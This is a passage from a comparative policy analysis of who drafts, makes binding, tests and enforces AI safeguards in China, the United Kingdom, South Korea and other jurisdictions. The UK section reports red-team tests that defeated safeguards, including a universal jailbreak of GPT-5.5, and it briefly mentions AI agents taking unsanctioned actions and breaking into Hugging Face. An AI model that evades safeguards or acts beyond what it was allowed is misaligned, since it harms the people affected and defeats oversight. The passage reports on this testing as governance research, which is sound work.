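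Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed non-profit research institution with unusually good access to regulators. Its director chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, whose vice-chairs come from state bodies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the lab, explained version 2.0 of TC260's framework in a commentary on the CAC's website. China Daily (2025) quotes him as calling the framework's emphasis on human control a "major leap".

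The laboratory's access does not give it authority over companies, however. If it decides that a model has crossed a red line, no company has to respond. Its director could help turn its thresholds into a national standard through the working group, but other members would have a say, and another body would have to make the standard binding. Concordia AI is further from the state and describes itself as an independent social enterprise, though it belongs to the same working group.

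Neither the laboratory nor Concordia AI is a commercial AI company that wrote a policy for its own products. Their exact status does not matter much to the question of who drafts the frameworks, because public bodies and civil society are on the same side of the split between producers.

The laboratory is harder to classify because it also trains models. Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina, describes AgentDoG, a set of safety monitors that the laboratory built from open models and released publicly. The laboratory therefore has some of a developer's practical knowledge, which may be why it could write detailed thresholds when TC260 did not. Developers' staff have also contributed to other expert texts, including those of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses 24 countries'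 readiness and recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment.

### The emergency-response proposal

Zhang and colleagues want to make safety frameworks part of China's system for handling disasters. The political basis for this already exists in the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, close to the threshold in California's SB 53.

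China's Emergency Response Law divides disaster handling into four phases. The table lists the proposed measures for each phase and how far they would work for open-weight models, given what Tse and colleagues say about the release of such models.

| Phase | What the proposal asks for | Once anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers set capability thresholds in advance and prepare protections for each | Works only if they act before release |
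| Monitoring and early warning | Developers and outsiders test models regularly, and companies watch for suspicious requests | Outsiders can still test, but the developer cannot see how people use the model |
| Response and rescue | Developers suspend or restrict access | Developers cannot recall copies |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Developers investigate failures and update their protections | Users can ignore the update |

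Because Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, the proposal would depend heavily on the first phase, whose main recommendation is that regulators should require tests for catastrophic risk and oblige frontier developers to maintain a safety framework. Voluntary frameworks may not last. Zhang and colleagues point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

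Regulators could make a fairly small legal change by adding tests for help with biological weapons to the assessment that chatbots already undergo before release. But they would also have to widen the assessment's scope, because the current rules concern public-facing services, and a company may use a dangerous model internally before releasing it.

TC260's existing emergency guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

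### AI agents and the rules that already bind

TC260's work on AI agents is another possible route. In 2026 the committee published a report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. A basic security framework for agents will probably come first. Most of the report deals with immediate problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help prevent a loss of control.

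Chinese standards can acquire legal force quickly. In January 2025, TC260 mapped the standards needed to carry out its first framework, and within nine months some of them, on labelling AI content, were in effect. But labelling served the CAC's long-standing interest in controlling information. Tests for biological weapons or loss of control do not serve that interest as directly, so standards for them may not take effect as quickly.

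So far, neither route has produced a binding duty to test frontier models for catastrophic capabilities. The national legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but Concordia AI found that the change created no new obligations for developers. China also introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, but export controls restrict who may receive a technology and do not necessarily require safety tests. Concordia AI does not expect the new controls to end open-weight releases.

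The closest thing to a binding rule is a set of ethics review measures that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued in April 2026. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a further expert review. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but officials removed that qualification.

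These measures could apply to a dangerous model earlier than the CAC's pre-release checks. However, a company's own committee carries out the initial review unless the company hires an outside centre, and much of the detail depends on standards that CAICT and another institute plan to write. China will have a binding catastrophic-risk safeguard if those standards require committees to consider dangerous capabilities; otherwise, ethics review will be a general research procedure that may not address catastrophic risk.

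### Where the dividing line runs

| Stage | TC260's framework | Shanghai and Concordia framework | Industry commitments | Content and companion rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Bodies under the CAC, with company experts | A state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise | A state-backed alliance and its members | The CAC and other ministries |
| Making it binding | Nobody | Nobody | Each company, by signing | The CAC and other ministries |
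| Testing compliance | Left to the company | Left to the company, though outsiders test capabilities | Left to the company | The company first, then officials |
| Enforcing | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | The CAC and other ministries |

In China, state bodies write both catastrophic-risk and present-harm safeguards, and companies contribute to both. The difference is whether the safeguards are binding. Companies must obey the rules on content and AI companions, but they can decide whether to follow a red line on biological weapons.

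Under the coding used for the other countries, developers hold three stages for catastrophic risk by default, because nobody outside the company makes the texts binding, checks compliance or enforces them. For present harm, officials clearly hold two of those stages and share the third, testing, with companies. The split therefore counts as altered, though it would count as present if official review were enough to give the state control of testing. Either label leaves out a large difference from the United States. Before SB 53, American developers held these stages because they had written and adopted their own safeguards, whereas most Chinese developers hold them because nobody else does.

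This result contradicts the American-law view, which predicted that Chinese officials would control all four stages. The CAC faces no congressional deadlock or First Amendment challenge, yet it has left catastrophic risk to soft law. The knowledge explanation fits the result only slightly better, because people outside the commercial developers wrote the thresholds and ran many of the tests, although they had foreign frameworks to learn from. Sheehan and Singer also note that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature, which gives regulators some reason to wait before setting a compulsory limit.

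The mandate explanation fits the missing duties better, because the CAC's authority grew out of its control of online content. But the CAC already reviews public chatbots before release and writes new measures without a vote in the legislature, so a lack of legal power cannot be the whole reason. Political priorities seem at least as important. Sheehan and Singer think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, and TC260's latest framework calls promoting innovation the first priority. In May 2026, an expert in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Chinese leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but had not made up their minds about it. Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in a public speech that July, which DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes as his first known reference to it.

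## Who produces safeguards in the United Kingdom, where the testing institute has no legal powers

The United Kingdom has no law aimed at frontier models, but its AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, compared with about 40 people in the EU's AI safety unit. The institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. With expertise alone, officials have so far taken over part of the testing, while developers still decide what their catastrophic-risk safeguards contain and whether to follow them.

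### An institute that needed no statute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, when he hosted a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Parliament did not need to pass a law, because British ministers can set up a research unit inside a department and pay for it from the department's budget. The institute existed before EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. But it had no authority over anyone outside government, and a later minister could redirect or close it without asking Parliament.

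Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, did redirect the institute. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), quotes the government's broad early description of AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. In February 2025 Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It now concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It still does some work on present harm through a team, run with the Home Office, that studies criminal uses of AI, including making child abuse images.

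By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year to spend, but some of the expertise Britain has built up leaves government. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

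In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) used the history of factory inspection to explain why a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. Parliament's restrictions on child labour in the mills achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed its first four inspectors. The comparison leaves out a difference in legal powers. The inspectors could enter a mill and enforce limits that Parliament had set, whereas the institute's scientists can test a model only if its developer agrees, and Parliament has set no limits for them to enforce.

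### How the institute gets a model to test

Each test depends on the developer's consent. The developer gives the institute access to a model, often shortly before release. Staff check whether the model can help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it can escape human control. They also try to defeat its safeguards. They report their findings to the developer and publish some of them. The developer then decides what to change and when to release the model. CAISI, the American testing centre, also relies on agreements with developers.

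The companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to submit new models for testing, but within months a parliamentary committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, called on the next government to name the companies that did not submit theirs, according to Wired-Gov. The companies had broken no law, so bad publicity was the only sanction available.

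Access later improved. The government signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December, but ministers were still negotiating for access in the autumn of 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described several weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google DeepMind's newest models, but did not say whether the tests had begun before its release.

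The institute had to ask for the models because it had no legal right to see them. Washington was also involved in the talks. After the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models that June, British officials knew that a company's goodwill might not be enough to secure access.

### Whether the tests change anything

The institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards are its best-documented success. From May 2025 it examined the protections for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, and for GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous conversations. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on ways to defeat the protections.

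That September, OpenAI said it had responded with engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement, and new training for the classifiers that flag dangerous requests. The company had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, but it was also admitting that outsiders had found many weaknesses. An outsider using only the public product would probably have found fewer.

The institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that made the model answer every harmful cyber request in a set OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the version it provided for checking had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

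The testers influenced the safeguards both times. But in the GPT-5.5 case, nobody outside the company established whether the changes were good enough, and the institute had no power to delay the release for another round of testing. A determined developer can therefore treat the tests as advice and release on its own schedule.

According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its staff had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But the time they needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute may deserve some credit for the increase, but the developers were also doing their own research and had their own reasons to stop criminals from using their models.

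Testing carries risks too. The unsanctioned actions by AI agents that the institute disclosed in July 2026 happened during its own tests. A public tester is less likely than a company to hide such events for commercial reasons, but it still needs its own safeguards.

### A London developer with an American owner

Google DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has its headquarters there. Google bought it in 2014, so Britain usually has none in counts of frontier developers by nationality. The British government still has an advantage over most others without a frontier developer of their own, because many of the people who build Gemini work within its jurisdiction. Parliament could place duties on their employer as it does on any London company.

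Google DeepMind is based in London, but that has not made it unusually cooperative. After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the company told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. Testing at that stage can still lead to fixes, but it cannot inform the decision to release. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, partly because it had been slow to publish a safety report. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments had no legal force, so the parliamentarians could do no more than embarrass the company.

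### The law on present harm

Parliament finished its main statute on online harm, the Online Safety Act 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. The Act requires platforms and search services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes the detailed codes, can demand information from companies, and can fine them up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

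Ofcom has used the act against Itai Tech, a little-known AI company that ran a "nudify" site, where visitors could upload a photograph of a clothed person and receive a fake naked image. Ofcom opened an investigation in May 2025. In November it fined the company £50,000 for failing to use effective age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer a formal request for information. The fines were small, and the larger one punished Itai Tech for letting children reach pornography, not for helping people to humiliate women. Still, a public body had set the duty, and it found the breach and imposed a penalty within about six months without needing the company's consent.

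The act was less useful for products Parliament had not foreseen. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content with each other is largely outside it, and in February 2026 the government promised to close that gap. Grok was easier to regulate under the act because xAI had built it into a social network. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and within days X restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people. The European Commission opened its own investigation two weeks after Ofcom did.

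The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, has an inherited mandate, which it used against Snap in October 2023. It issued a preliminary notice that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot popular with teenagers. If the regulator had confirmed the notice, Snap might have had to withdraw My AI in Britain. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The regulator could act without knowing more about language models than Snap did, because a statute required the assessment and the regulator had the power to reject a poor one. The AI Security Institute has no such statute or power.

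Criminal law fills other gaps. Making a realistic fake photograph of child sexual abuse was already a crime, because Parliament had extended an older law to cover such images in 1994. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, after victims and Charlotte Owen, a member of the House of Lords, campaigned for it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which ministers introduced in February 2025, set a maximum of five years in prison for possessing, making or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images.

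Ministers later added a provision to that bill allowing approved developers and child-protection charities to test whether a model can produce such images. Testers had previously risked committing a crime. Parliament therefore had to change the law to enable testing for this present harm, whereas the institute could start testing for biological risks as soon as a developer agreed.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) treats discrimination and data-protection law as the main legal protections, but lists problems with testing before deployment, remedies for victims and a fragmented set of regulators. A frontier model may get closer public scrutiny before release in Britain than a hiring program does, but a rejected job applicant can rely on a binding law.

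### Two years of promised legislation

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a majority of more than 170 seats that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, it then promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for those companies but named no bill. In November 2024 Kyle said he would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

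Kyle expected to legislate on AI in 2025. Ministers delayed the bill, and press reports linked the delay to their wish to stay close to the Trump administration. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which pushed it into the next parliamentary session. That session opened in May 2026 with a King's Speech that contained no AI bill.

In a House of Lords debate that June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one member complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI safety. The member thought ministers feared impeding growth and saw Europe as a warning. These reasons are political, since a British government with a large majority faces no equivalent of a Senate deadlock and no court can strike down an act of Parliament.

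After the break-in at Hugging Face, Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what the reporting requirements were for such incidents. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, also pressed him about regulation. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

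Public bodies can produce some of the measures the government announced on 12 October without anything from developers, because those measures don't change the models. In two pilots, officials had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and Narayan extended the programme. He also promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Such measures make a catastrophe less likely or less damaging.

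The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". No British official could enforce that instruction, but the government said it would look at strengthening a bill already before Parliament, including on loss of control and near-miss reporting.

### The October clause

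The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Members of the Lords had already tried to use it to regulate AI. An amendment list that Parliament published in August includes proposals from Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. She used one to ask whether the bill covered chatbots and the language models behind them. Another would have given the AI Security Institute a formal role in deciding whether a digital service endangers public safety.

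The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consultation with industry, ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation, which consists of regulations they write under powers from an act.

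A critic's account makes the clause sound much stronger. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers would gain very broad discretion to:

- inspect AI companies anywhere in the world;
- test their systems;
- require developers to test their own models;
- impose sanctions on companies that do not comply.

Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament little chance to examine it.

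The two descriptions are compatible because a clause can give ministers wide powers for a narrow stated purpose. The regulations would determine how much of that power ministers used, which makes the clause hard to code. If it passed, ministers could impose duties on developers, but no developer would have a new duty until the regulations were made.

The clause would also apply to developers indirectly. Smith says that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, or built on one with open weights, the bill could cover the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The power would therefore depend on who a developer's customers were. It suits the risk of a cyberattack on the electricity grid better than the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that a developer uses only internally might not be covered, even though one of the two models that broke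 into Hugging Face had not been released.

The rest of the bill would impose binding duties. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that a regulated organisation would have to give notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, even if the incident had not yet disrupted a service. The organisations the article lists are digital services, managed service providers and data centres. If an AI agent broke into one of them, the victim would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would have to do so only if it was also regulated.

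The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December.

### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee did not think a clause in a cybersecurity bill would be enough, and opened an inquiry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned the institute and senior officials.

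*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, came out on 18 November. It praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but finds ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Sorting the gaps by stage makes them easier to compare with those in other countries.

| Stage | What the committee found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Drafting | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds; controls on training, containment and use inside the company; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
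| Testing | A legal right of access to models; independent verification of safety claims; safety evidence before release; mandatory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Enforcing | Power to restrict or halt a model; liability and redress |

Half of the gaps concern testing, the stage at which Britain is strongest. The institute can tell whether a model is dangerous only if it receives the model, and it must rely on the information that developers or whistleblowers choose to give it. A statute that filled any of the gaps would also make a safeguard binding, which is the stage missing from the table.

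The committee wants targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also suggests a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It is in effect calling for a regulator, because someone would have to set the thresholds, demand the models and order a halt, and the committee points out that the institute is not one. It insists that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. This directly challenges the practice of letting each developer set its own limits.

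A select committee can recommend a law but cannot introduce one for the government, and ministers normally reply to its recommendations within two months. The report carries some political weight because the committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, but the government has received similar advice before and postponed its bill.

### Whether legal powers would cost the institute its access

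Developers currently have good reasons to let the institute test their models. They get free testing by specialists, some of whom can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons, and the institute cannot punish them for what it finds. If the institute could block a release, a company's lawyers might insist on sharing only what the law required. OpenAI could have met a simple duty to provide access by sending only the finished model, without the unreleased safeguards and the monitors' reasoning that made the 2025 tests so productive.

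Britain's position makes this worry more serious, because most frontier developers are abroad and a company could decide that the British market was not worth the trouble. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping the country in touch with American and Chinese progress while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

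Those figures do not show that a frontier law would drive models away. The UK had no such law, so something else must explain its 7 percent, perhaps privacy rules or ordinary commercial decisions. The EU figure is only four points higher, even though the EU has the AI Act and much other digital regulation. The research also measures when the public gets a model, not whether a government institute can test it.

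The committee replies that voluntary cooperation fails when it matters most. It does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about a risk. The missing models of 2024 support the first point, and GPT-5.5 comes close to illustrating the third. Even if the institute avoids legal powers to protect its access, companies may withdraw that access when its findings are inconvenient to them.

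The dispute is about whether developers would still volunteer more than the law required. The European Commission can now demand access to a model, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still testing new models in September 2026, so legal powers and cooperation can evidently coexist, at least for a few weeks. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so the example mainly supports giving testing and enforcement to different bodies. Britain could keep the institute as a scientific partner and give a regulator the power to stop a release. Developers would still worry about whether the institute passed its findings to the regulator, so Parliament would also have to decide whether it should.

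### Who holds each stage

| Stage | Safeguards against catastrophic risk | Safeguards against present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Developers, with encouragement from British officials | Parliament and ministers, with detailed codes from Ofcom |
| Making it binding | Each developer, by its own promise | Parliament |
| Testing compliance | Developers, and the institute when they consent | Companies first; Ofcom and the data-protection regulator can demand evidence |
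| Enforcing | Nobody outside the company | Ofcom, the data-protection regulator, police and courts |

British officials influenced the safety policies that developers wrote. Before the Bletchley summit, the government published a guide to good safety practice and asked leading companies to publish their own policies. It then co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea. But it let each company decide what level of danger was too high, and the first gap the committee identified is that the state still has not defined such a level. Parliament set the limit itself for sexual deepfakes.

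Parliament has repeatedly made safeguards against present harm binding, but it has never done so for frontier models as such. The October clause could change this for developers that supply essential services, depending on the regulations.

The institute has given the state a significant role in testing. It usually examines capabilities and safeguards, but does not audit whether a company has kept every promise in its framework. For present harm, regulators more often investigate after a product is in use. Testing is therefore the only stage at which a British public body can be more active on catastrophic risk than on present harm.

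Ofcom could fine a little-known website a total of £55,000, but nobody could have fined OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 before the institute had verified its safeguards.

Developers handle three stages of producing safeguards against catastrophic risk, and public bodies handle the same three for present harm. The United Kingdom therefore counts as having the split, so it is closer to the United States of 2023 to 2025 than the EU or China is.

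The American-law view predicted that Parliament would make the institute's standards binding, but Parliament has not. The knowledge explanation correctly predicted that public experts would take over some of the testing, but developers still control every other stage despite those experts' growing expertise. The mandate explanation fits best, since it predicted that developers would keep control while the institute lacked legal powers. It does not explain why the institute still lacks those powers after two years of promises from a government with a large majority. Ministers' fear of losing investment, models and American goodwill explains that better.

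A defender of the American-law view could cite that last fear as support. Britain depends on American models, and its ministers negotiated with Washington to keep the institute's access to them. American policy may therefore have discouraged a British law, even though American law did not prevent one. This argument is plausible, but the cause it identifies is American power over the supply of models, which a change to the US Constitution or a new federal statute would not necessarily remove.

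## What legal structure predicts when more jurisdictions are compared

In a wider set of countries, governments mostly impose binding duties on companies their regulators already supervised, such as banks and online platforms. Very few impose them on the companies that build AI models. Among twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, only the European Union and South Korea impose binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and South Korea's law does not name any catastrophic risk. Whether a jurisdiction is federal explains little of this pattern.

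### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Kenya and Peru to Japan and Germany. They searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and found 101 texts relevant to general-purpose AI. They then coded these texts section by section. In all, 382 sections addressed at least one of four areas of governance:

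- assessing risks to a whole sector or society;
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

The AI model Claude helped extract most of the records. Researchers checked every field against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Half of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own at national level. The number of provisions a jurisdiction publishes is a poor guide to their legal force, since none of Japan's 25 is binding.

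However, companies can face more pressure than a rule's legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence.

The study also identified 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Of these, 113 (78 percent) existed before they took on that role, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. This supports the mandate explanation's claim that governments everywhere started with the authorities they already had.

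Companies and agencies mostly assess themselves. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow or require an independent evaluator, with some offering a choice. The duties fall on organisations that use AI (43 provisions) about as often as on those that supply it (40). Self-assessment is therefore not reserved for frontier developers, which weakens the idea that it results from their superior knowledge. Outside evaluation, where it appears, often comes from another field, as in Dubai's financial free zone, which certifies AI systems through its data-protection commissioner.

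### Where weapons and loss of control appear

Eleven of the provisions on risk assessment mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and eleven mention loss of control. All but one of those that call for an assessment before release are European. The exception is in AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. Several others, such as Taiwan's risk classification, provide for a public authority to watch for the danger but require nothing of developers.

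Prohibitions are even less likely to cover these dangers. Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, one concerns such weapons and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Most protect children, guard against manipulation or defend human rights, and older law often already banned the conduct in these areas.

Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control are in Emirati texts. Governments also describe the danger so differently that one developer could not meet all their rules with a single test:

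- Emirati ethics principles say AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- New South Wales, an Australian state, asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and real-time "kill switches".
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code tells a developer not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

No prohibition in the dataset takes effect at a set level of capability. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, so some governments may have stricter weapons rules that the study did not count. In civilian law, though, public bodies outside the EU have written about catastrophic risk only in non-binding texts, much as China's have.

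### South Korea's one statute

South Korea has a general AI statute and a ministry to enforce it, both of which the American-law view says the United States lacks. The Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The day before, the president signed the decree that supplies its details, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

The Act regulates "high-impact" AI according to its use. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten areas, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and student assessment. The decree adds "high-performance" AI. A system qualifies only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology and has a sufficiently severe potential impact. In the EU, crossing the lower computing threshold is enough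 by itself to create the presumption of systemic risk.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of high-performance AI may have to carry out a risk management plan and protect users throughout a system's life. The law firm BKL describes these as minimum duties to reduce "foreseeable risks" and prepare for accidents.

The risks that Schwab and colleagues found in the Act concern critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, or cut across sectors. They do not include biological weapons or loss of control. A developer could therefore argue that a plan without any test for biological weapons complies, unless the science ministry decides that such misuse is foreseeable.

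Officials know about these dangers, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the omission. The Act allows the science minister to operate a public AI Safety Institute, whose task is to support the safety duties. A presentation by Korea AISI (2025) lists both loss of control and weapons information among the risks of general-purpose AI.

Politics explains more. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) argues that the ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority into AI, and had to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers. It copied a milder form of the EU's approach. When pressure for lighter rules grew, the ministry used its own rule-making to change how the law worked instead of asking the legislature to amend the Act. Park, a law professor, criticises the ministry's choices, although it helped fund his research.

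#### Whether developers must test their models

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about South Korea. Their abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But their section on evaluation lists two such duties, one in the EU's AI Act and one in Article 30 of the Korean Act, and a later passage also says that South Korea has binding evaluation duties. The citation of Article 30 adds to the doubt, because Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the safety duties for high-performance AI in Article 32.

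Read cautiously, South Korean law requires developers to manage risk, but it is unclear whether it separately requires them to test the model. A company can write a risk management plan without running a demanding test.

#### What the Act has changed so far

The ministry's draft notice on safety would set reporting deadlines, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Operators would have to submit results within three months of confirmation that the rules cover them, and again every year. They would have one month to report new risks and seven days to report a serious incident.

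The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the software industry group BSA (2026) asked the ministry not to finish it until an official review of the whole Act was over. BSA also wanted longer deadlines and a list of the harms that would make an incident reportable.

Enforcement has barely begun in South Korea. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government said no domestic service yet counted as high-impact, and very few models would meet the high-performance test.

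On paper, the same producers handle both kinds of AI under the Act. The legislature made the duties binding, the ministry writes and enforces the detailed rules, and companies assess their own systems first. The statute would therefore count as having no split between producers, but only if the high-performance duty is treated as a catastrophic-risk safeguard, even though the law doesn't name any catastrophe.

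### The 24-country assessment

The second dataset includes the United States and China. For the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. They treated the top two grades as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

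| Area | Share of grades in the top two |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, including for agents and open models | 27% |

Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and five for controlling deployment. This result, like the provision-by-provision study, suggests governments find it easier to write about AI safety than to check or stop a system. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the others, although the sample includes only three from the poorest group.

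The people who made the assessment had interests in its results. The writing group came from Chinese universities, a Beijing safety institute and the World Internet Conference. Contributors included staff of Chinese AI companies, which AI rules affect. Foreign experts also took part, and one of the two leaders works at the University of Cambridge. The conference charted the results by country but gave no overall scores or ranking, so readers can compare the largely Chinese team's grades for China and its rivals only one indicator at a time.

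Some of the grading rules may favour China. A country gains credit for requiring companies to file AI systems before deployment and for ordering products off the market. China's internet regulator does both, mainly to control content. The grades for legislation also count departmental measures, the form most Chinese AI rules take. Any country can earn a high grade for rules on deepfakes or chatbots without addressing catastrophic risk, so the assessment is weak evidence of whether different producers handle the two kinds of harm.

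### Testing the predictors

The table sorts the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study by two possible predictors. It counts only domestic rules for France and Germany, and only federal rules for the United Arab Emirates. The first two rows leave out the EU because it is not a state.

| Group | Jurisdictions | With any binding provision | With binding duties on model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
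| Federal states | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Unitary states | 11 | 5 | 1 (South Korea) |
| With a public testing body | 11 | 7 | 2 (EU, South Korea) |
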